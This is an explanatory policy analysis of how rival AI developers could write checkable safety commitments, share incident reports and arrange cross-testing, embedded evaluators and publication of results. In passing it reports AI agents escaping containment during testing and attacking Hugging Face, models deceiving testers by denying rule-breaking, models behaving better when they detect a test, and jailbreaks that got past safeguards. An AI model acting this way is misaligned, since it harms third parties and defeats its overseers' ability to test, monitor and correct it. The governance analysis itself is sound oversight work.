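The declaration is a joint agreement about the security of supplies and does not reward any member for relaxing its safety measures, so it is not a side deal either. Because it targets theft and illicit transfers, it does not obviously conflict with licensed chip sales. It could still make a wider safety agreement harder to reach if China sees it as an attempt to exclude the country. In VOA's paraphrase, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

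### Four remedies and their record

The members of a safety agreement could disclose any contract, licence or investment that affects what they have promised. This would help most when two developers each think they are the only seller. States already have similar duties. The UN Charter requires them to register their treaties, to discourage secret ones, and WTO members must notify one another of their subsidies. Many WTO members report late or not at all, so a duty to disclose needs a penalty for late or missing reports.

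If a defence contract is classified, a neutral person with a security clearance could read it and report only whether any term conflicts with the agreement. Publicity can also help the buyer. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that "divide-and-conquer" offers, which treat some parties better than others to win them all over, can succeed when everyone sees the offers, but not when the offers are private and a party that receives an unexpected offer assumes the others' offers are unchanged. Disclosing contracts to a neutral secretariat may therefore be better than publishing every offer.

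Under an *equal-treatment clause*, a party that offers special terms to one member must offer them to all. In the all-or-nothing example, a buyer would have to offer each developer more than 14. If all six accepted, it would pay more than 84, the whole loss from the collapse. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) finds that banning unequal offers typically makes such bargaining less wasteful. The ban reduces the number of deals when, as here, each party becomes more willing to sell as others sell. But it does not protect against panic, because if all six developers expect a collapse, each will accept a small payment.

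Trade law and debt relief both have equal-treatment rules. WTO members must generally give one another the same tariff terms, although free-trade areas are exempt. The Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, requires a debtor country to seek comparable relief from its other creditors, so that the money one lender gives up does not go to repaying another. An equal-treatment clause in an AI agreement would bind an outside buyer only if the buyer signed it too. Altman's request for equal terms did not bind the department, which kept its designation of Anthropic. The clause should also exempt disclosed payments for complying, because it would otherwise prohibit compensation used to persuade a reluctant party to join.

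*Spare membership*, or having more members than an agreement needs, has worked in climate policy. The Paris Agreement of 2015 had a 55% threshold like Kyoto's, but measured against global emissions, and enough countries joined that it survived when the United States withdrew. It also lets each country choose its own target, so staying in is easy. An AI agreement may be unable to copy this. There are only a few frontier developers, and safeguards against misuse fail if even one of them drops out, so drafting cannot create a spare member.

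Governments could also adopt *common terms for buying AI*, such as refusing any model that skipped the agreed tests and never asking developers to shorten them. Government contracts would then reward compliance. The closest precedent is the arrangement on export credits that a group of mostly wealthy countries has used since 1978. It limits how generously each government may finance its exporters' sales, so that foreign customers cannot play one government off against another. Members must report certain offers in advance, and other members may match them. China has not joined, so Chinese lenders can still undercut the common terms.

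Hegseth's order gave every AI supplier the same reason to drop its own limits, which shows that common terms can also work against a safety agreement. Whether common terms help therefore depends on the largest buyers wanting the agreement to succeed. None of the four remedies is publicly known to have been tested against a determined buyer in an AI safety agreement, so the case for them rests on theory and experience in other fields.

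## Writing commitments that can be checked

A signatory can escape an agreement without a side deal if the wording lets it carry on as before. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). It is hard to say whether any of the three broke its promise, because the public version named no models and set no dates.

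### Rewriting a loose promise

Suppose a developer promises to "test models before release". It can keep this promise by running one short test on its best-known model. It can treat the public launch as the release, even if large customers have been using the model for a month. It can also withhold the results, or launch the model despite bad ones. Customers and regulators may still give it the same credit as a developer that tests thoroughly.

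| Question | What the loose promise leaves open | A version that an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The developer chooses | Every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and every retrained version of it |
| Which test? | Any test | The cyber and biological tests in the annex, run by the laboratory named there on the version that customers will use |
| By when? | Some time before "release" | At least 30 days before anyone outside the company gets access, apart from the laboratory |
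| Who gets the results? | Nobody | The secretariat gets the full report and all members get the scores, within five days |
| What follows? | Nothing | No outside access while a score is above the annex's limit, unless the laboratory confirms that the listed safeguard works |

The numbers are only examples, although California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same computing threshold. With these terms, a checker can compare the date on the laboratory's report with the date the first customer got access, without having to judge whether the developer took testing seriously.

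Precise terms can still miss dangerous models. A developer could train a model just below the threshold, and better methods will eventually produce the same capability with less computing power. Members could therefore put the duties in the main text and the thresholds and tests in an annex that a majority vote can update. The promise in the table would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. Preventing a similar break-in would take a separate promise about how developers isolate their tests.

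A checker also needs records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares three ways to check a company against its safety framework, the document that explains how it will manage severe risks. The first is to grade the promises as written, but the result may depend heavily on how the reviewer interprets them. The second is to translate the promises into controls, which are specific steps the company can show it has taken, and check those. For the testing promise, a control might be a release system that blocks a launch until the laboratory's report is on file. The third is to grade how mature the company's processes are. Controls seem best suited to an agreement between rivals because a reviewer can usually give a yes-or-no answer.

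### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These commitments are separate from the White House Accord of 2026.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every question where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest with 4 (13%).

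| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without its safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting weights as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, because they score the data company Palantir at zero in one and 100% in the other. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure.

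The score for marking AI-generated content is partly misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%.

The testing commitment is the closest to the loose promise above. Seven companies published evidence that their own staff had tried to make their models misbehave, and eight published evidence that outsiders had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. The scope of the commitments was also a problem. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then released. The September version applied to models more powerful than a company's own best model, so it could release a slightly weaker but still dangerous one without testing it.

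Two of the researchers scored every company separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, about one in four. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents. One question was whether a company protects children. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

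Public documents can make a company's compliance look worse or better than it is. A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, although at least one company published evidence on each of the three questions about weights. A company can also publish an impressive description of a programme that it barely runs.

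The scores also can't show whether signing changed what a company did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and account for each company's role in the industry. They also recommend that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months.

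### Promises to report incidents

In their second White House commitment, the companies promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. All 16 received the point for joining a suitable forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. A company could therefore get credit by taking part in the consortium without sharing information. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government nonpublic information.

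Members should specify which incidents to report, how soon, and to whom, as well as what the first report must contain and what event starts the reporting period. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

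A deadline that runs from discovery is fair to a developer that could not have known sooner, but it also gives more time to a developer that doesn't look. Under that rule, a developer in OpenAI's position in July would have met the deadline however long it took to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. Members could promise to search their logs within, say, 48 hours of any member or victim reporting an attack that AI agents may have carried out. A checker could then ask for the record of the search.

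A secretariat that receives no reports cannot tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported it. One remedy is to have a named executive at each company sign a statement every quarter, reporting any incidents or confirming that there were none. A missing statement is then an obvious breach. A false one is harder to catch, but the executive is personally on record, and an employee who knows it is false has a specific claim to contradict.

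### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) recounts that each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Because the promise had a deadline and called for a public document, outsiders could check whether companies kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes the documents published as of March 2025, and a later version updates the index to December 2025.

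| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework, by the deadline or within weeks of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| A framework, later in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

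More than half of the companies roughly met the deadline, but six had published nothing ten months after it. NVIDIA may have had little time, because it was not among the original 16 and the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added the later signatories only on 7 February 2025. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it has signed the EU Code, which requires providers of the most advanced models to give the AI Office a framework but not to publish all of it.

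The promise was much less precise about what a framework should contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is, but the 54% suggests that most companies could have promised considerably more.

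None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Like the White House study, theirs measures what companies wrote, not what they did. Its rating of Anthropic predates the company's February 2026 policy.

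Some frameworks became vaguer over time. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had described one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, it removed the number and dates and referred only to "historical rates".

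Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more precise on this point. It defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as would normally take two, and compares this with the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models. But Anthropic itself decides whether its models have reached the threshold. A precise definition makes that decision easier to criticise, though outsiders still lack the internal data needed to check it.

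Laws that penalise broken promises may encourage companies to promise less. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so every precise sentence in the framework adds some legal risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet Californian and EU rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. This separation may simply be tidier, but it could also keep regulators from enforcing the more ambitious promises. A shared agreement can reduce the problem by setting minimum terms, so that a company cannot lower its risk of a fine by writing a vaguer framework.

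### Promises that depend on competitors

An escape clause lets a party suspend its commitment in stated circumstances. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework singled out this clause.

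OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

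Anthropic has changed its promises more fundamentally. In 2023 it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Stelling and colleagues quote a pre-2026 version of the policy in which Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, so the pledge was less absolute than it sounded. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral pledge to pause.

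In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, whereas OpenAI's safeguards apply until a competitor gives it a reason to loosen them.

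The argument for such clauses is that they make promises realistic. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A company under that pressure might abandon an unconditional promise, and competitors who foresee this will not rely on it. A conditional promise is easier to believe and can also discourage cheating, as the threat to stop complying does in the repeated game.

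The argument against clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones is that one defection can free every other developer to do the same. Suppose each of six developers blocks 99% of attempts to misuse its model, and each reserves the right to drop to just above the level of its weakest rival. If one then releases a model that blocks 50%, the other five can fall to 51% without breaking a promise. Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks relative to other available models, and Stelling and colleagues report concerns that such provisions could weaken standards across the industry. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception, and signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can write the exception into them.

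Which argument is stronger depends on the precaution. If a precaution works only when all six developers adopt it, one defection makes it useless, and the other five may as well stop. If each developer's precaution helps by itself, the other five in the earlier example still gain by continuing, and the six together lose 70 units if those five all invoke an escape clause. An escape clause is therefore easier to justify for safeguards against misuse than for precautions against accidents, because a rival's dangerous model can make safeguards against misuse pointless. Those safeguards still have some value if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain.

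A designer who accepts an escape clause can still limit it. An outside body, rather than the company seeking relief, should confirm that a named model lacks a named safeguard. The relief should cover only that safeguard and end after a fixed period unless the outside body renews it. The company should also notify the other members, so that they can try to bring the defector back into compliance before anyone else loosens its safeguards.

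Commitments that wait for competitors have the opposite problem, because if all six developers had policies like Anthropic's, each could be willing to act and still wait for proof that the others had begun. A participation threshold would solve this by making every commitment take effect on the same day. Anthropic's policy also doesn't specify which developers are "relevant" or what would make the company confident in them, so a competitor cannot tell what it would have to do to bring Anthropic's commitments into force.

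### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried this kind of self-regulation long before AI developers did. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers inherently unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI developers have had a similar problem since July 2026.

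Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to verify their assessments. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

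In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and from 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look worse at the start. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme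 failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. Later comparisons of individual plants also found no reduction in pollution from taking part, and some found that it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to real progress. But only non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it.

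The members' poor record has two explanations, both relevant to AI. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join to improve their image, and moral hazard, in which members make less effort because nobody can see how hard they are trying. Adverse selection could occur in AI if a developer with weak safeguards signed a vague agreement to look like its more careful competitors.

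The chemical association later introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping members that did not comply. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that these changes seem to have helped. He, Lenox and a colleague found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This is encouraging, particularly from a critic of the original programme, but the association made several changes at once, so the improvement can't be credited to outside verification alone.

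An outside auditor can also check only what the members promised. Under the original waste code, an auditor could have certified the company that saved office paper, and a loose testing promise could similarly allow certification of a developer that ran one short test.

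## Organising safety tests between competing developers

A developer that agrees to safety tests can still influence the results. It can choose which model to submit, who examines it, how long they have and which results become public. Testing also exposes valuable systems to outsiders, some of whom may work for a rival. A testing agreement therefore has to set out the whole procedure in advance, including what happens after a bad result.

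### Two rivals test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All were already on sale. Each company used the other's models through an API and relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

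Most of the tests measured the models' tendencies, such as whether they deceived or flattered people, rather than their capabilities. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which made them less useful but reduced their false statements. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) also worked more often on the Claude models than on o3 and o4-mini. According to Mint's summary, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule.

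Each company published some results that favoured its rival, which is some evidence that competitors can test one another honestly. But the exercise was an easy case because it involved no unreleased models and no one had to act on a bad result. Both companies also warned against treating the scores as exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than its rival's.

The companies later discussed a legally binding version. Some outlets treated the talks as current in September 2026, but 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarises the original report, places the discussions between the companies and their lawyers earlier in the year. The headline of The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that the companies came close but did not sign. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each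 Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but this is weak evidence because Ehsan wrote for an investment site and relied on another programme's summary of the reporting.

Ehsan suspects that legal liability was an obstacle. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, anyone harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), cited the same liability as a reason to expect cross-testing to work. Both may be right. A warning is useless if a company can ignore it without consequence, but a company that foresees the liability may prefer never to receive one. Nobody has shown that liability ended the talks. If it did, that would be a reason to require tests of every developer, so that volunteers aren't the only ones with warnings on file.

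### Which models and versions to test

A developer can keep its most dangerous systems out of an accord by offering only released models, and OpenAI and Anthropic's proposed terms covered only those. Rivals can already buy access to released models and test them, so a promise to allow testing adds little beyond relaxed filters and permission to publish.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why it is not enough to test only the final version of a model shortly before release. A model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors all its uses. And a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research assesses frontier models, so it would benefit from the wider access it recommends,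 but the July break-in supports its argument about internal use.

An accord could instead require a test before a model starts long tasks inside the company. The requirement would also have to apply to tests and training to cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Developers produce many versions during training, so testing all of them is impractical. A tester could examine versions at fixed intervals, plus a few others chosen without warning.

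Testers may also see a different version of a model from the one that customers or employees use. In 2023, the team that later became METR examined early versions of GPT-4. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the team would need to test the final version that OpenAI launched, and do its own fine-tuning (further training), before anyone could reliably judge that version's risks.

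One precaution is a cryptographic hash, a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if the file changes. The tester records the hash of the model's weights, and an inspector later checks that the version in use produces the same one. But identical weights can still behave differently. OpenAI explains in its guidance on outside evaluations that performance also depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and helps it recover from mistakes. The accord should require testers to record the harness and the safeguards as well as the weights.

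### Who tests, and who pays

A rival has the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to look for them, but also a reason to exaggerate them. Two companies that test each other's models might instead both be lenient, since each knows that the other will soon report on its own. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk proposed a larger scheme, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release.

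A larger group makes it harder to trade favours. The organisers can arrange the members in a random ring, with each testing the next, and draw a new ring every round. With three or more members, nobody tests its own tester. But a developer has to accept whichever rival it draws, including one it strongly distrusts.

An outside tester has less reason than a competitor to damage a developer, but it may depend on that developer for money or access. The developer can exploit this by choosing lenient testers, without asking for a favourable report. If it drops the strict ones, other testers will notice and have a reason to be lenient.

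OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the crudest conflict of interest, but assessors who hope to be hired again still have a reason to please the company. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That makes it less likely to need any one company's money, but it still needs each company's permission to evaluate that company's models again.

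An evaluator can have close commercial ties to the developer it assesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

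The best evidence on how to choose and pay testers comes from a trial of pollution audits at factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state already required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

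Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. The average effect was modest, but the researchers changed only the auditing, not the pollution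 limits.

The designers of a testing accord can copy most of this. Members could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, the secretariat could assign the testers, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. If a tester falsified five of 50 results, a second team that repeated ten randomly chosen tests would have a 69% chance of including at least one of the false ones. AI models can answer the same question differently each time, so the second team would have to allow for differences that don't come from falsification.

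AI testing lacks some of the conditions present in the Gujarat trial. The researchers there could check pollution readings against the physical world, whereas experts still disagree about what some AI tests measure. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified testers, and few organisations can assess a frontier model. The Gujarat plants faced a regulator that could impose costly penalties, which probably explains why they polluted less once the reports were honest. Members of a voluntary accord might ignore honest reports. The trial also tested its changes together, so it gives little guidance on whether random assignment would work without the common fund or the repeated measurements.

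### How much access, and how soon

A developer can weaken a test by delaying access. Suppose the tester has 30 days before a launch and the developer spends 20 of them setting up accounts and approving staff. The tester has ten days left, but the developer can truthfully say it observed the 30-day period. The period should start when the tester confirms that its access works, and the launch should wait until the period ends.

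Delay doesn't always mean a developer is acting in bad faith. Before the 2024 dispute over access for the British testing institute, developers had asked how long its tests would take and how it would report back, which their promise had not settled. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to carry out. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the institute's American counterpart, now called CAISI, covering models before and after release.

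The two institutes then tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their first joint evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the harder, apprentice-level ones. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before these results appeared, so people were already using it when the public learned of the weakness.

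METR and Redwood had even less time after the July break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers were first invited on site for two days, and two more invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

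Embedded evaluators are meant to avoid such hurried visits. In September 2026 Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to admit them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

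The terms vary widely, even among evaluators at OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms for METR's work at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

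| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Six people with access similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues | With staff OpenAI has approved, or others on request | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
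| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Whatever OpenAI declines to provide, though Transluce will report the refusals |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

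Anthropic has nearly kept its pledge with METR, although its other evaluators have much less access. OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge by mid-November. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but Altman had promised more than pilots.

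The scope of an assessment matters as much as the assessors' access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assessments of how OpenAI's models behave and how well its tests and monitors work. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would be the most important check for the other members of an accord. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover at least how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended.

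### Who sees the results

A developer that controls the reports can publish them selectively. Suppose four outside teams examine a model and one finds a serious problem. If the developer approves only the other three reports, the public gets the wrong impression even though every published statement is true.

Under contract excerpts published in November 2025, assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI, which released the excerpts, said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It had let METR, Apollo and others publish reports, but an outsider can't tell from these whether there are unpublished ones.

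Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, according to NDTV. Only those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. The others may publish subject to redactions, which they can challenge in public. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio has reviewed part of the company's August risk report. This lets the company observe how an evaluator behaves before giving up its veto, which protects trade secrets but may also encourage new evaluators to be agreeable.

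Even an evaluator that developers can't veto can have trouble publishing its evidence. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied around 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, in a project separate from its embedded work. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates. Readers therefore had to trust METR on part of its most important finding.

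Evaluators can help readers judge redactions without revealing the redacted text. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it had access to the full text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under an accord, the secretariat could receive the full report, so that someone outside the company has the evidence.

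Registering tests in advance would help prevent selective publication. Before work begins, the tester would file a list of its tests with the secretariat, which would publish it. Every test would then need a published result or a notice that the developer had blocked it. Testers should still be free to add tests when they find something unexpected.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but employees may say less if they know the company must approve or hear about a conversation. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and they argued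 that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide problems. Their dismissal gives them a grievance, but they also have direct experience of such collaborations.

Some results are more useful to other developers than to the public. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share these through the Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one member discovers a new jailbreak, for example, the others can check their own models before criminals start using it.

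Since the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't see whether every member contributes. A developer could free-ride by reading the others' warnings and keeping its own discoveries to itself. The Forum could publish the number of warnings each member had sent without revealing their contents. A member that had sent none would then have to explain why, although publishing a count might encourage members to send trivial warnings.

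### What each side may keep

A rival could use a testing agreement to learn from the system it is testing. If it asks a stronger model a million questions, it can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic's proposed ban on keeping each other's data addresses this, but neither company could easily verify that the other had deleted everything. Limits on the number and type of questions would be easier to enforce, because the company that runs the model can count them.

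A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to separate testing from competition. In early August, after the joint exercise but before the companies published it, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. WIRED reported that Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service, which prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that comparing rival systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Separate accounts for safety testing would make it easier to stop commercial misuse without stopping the tests.

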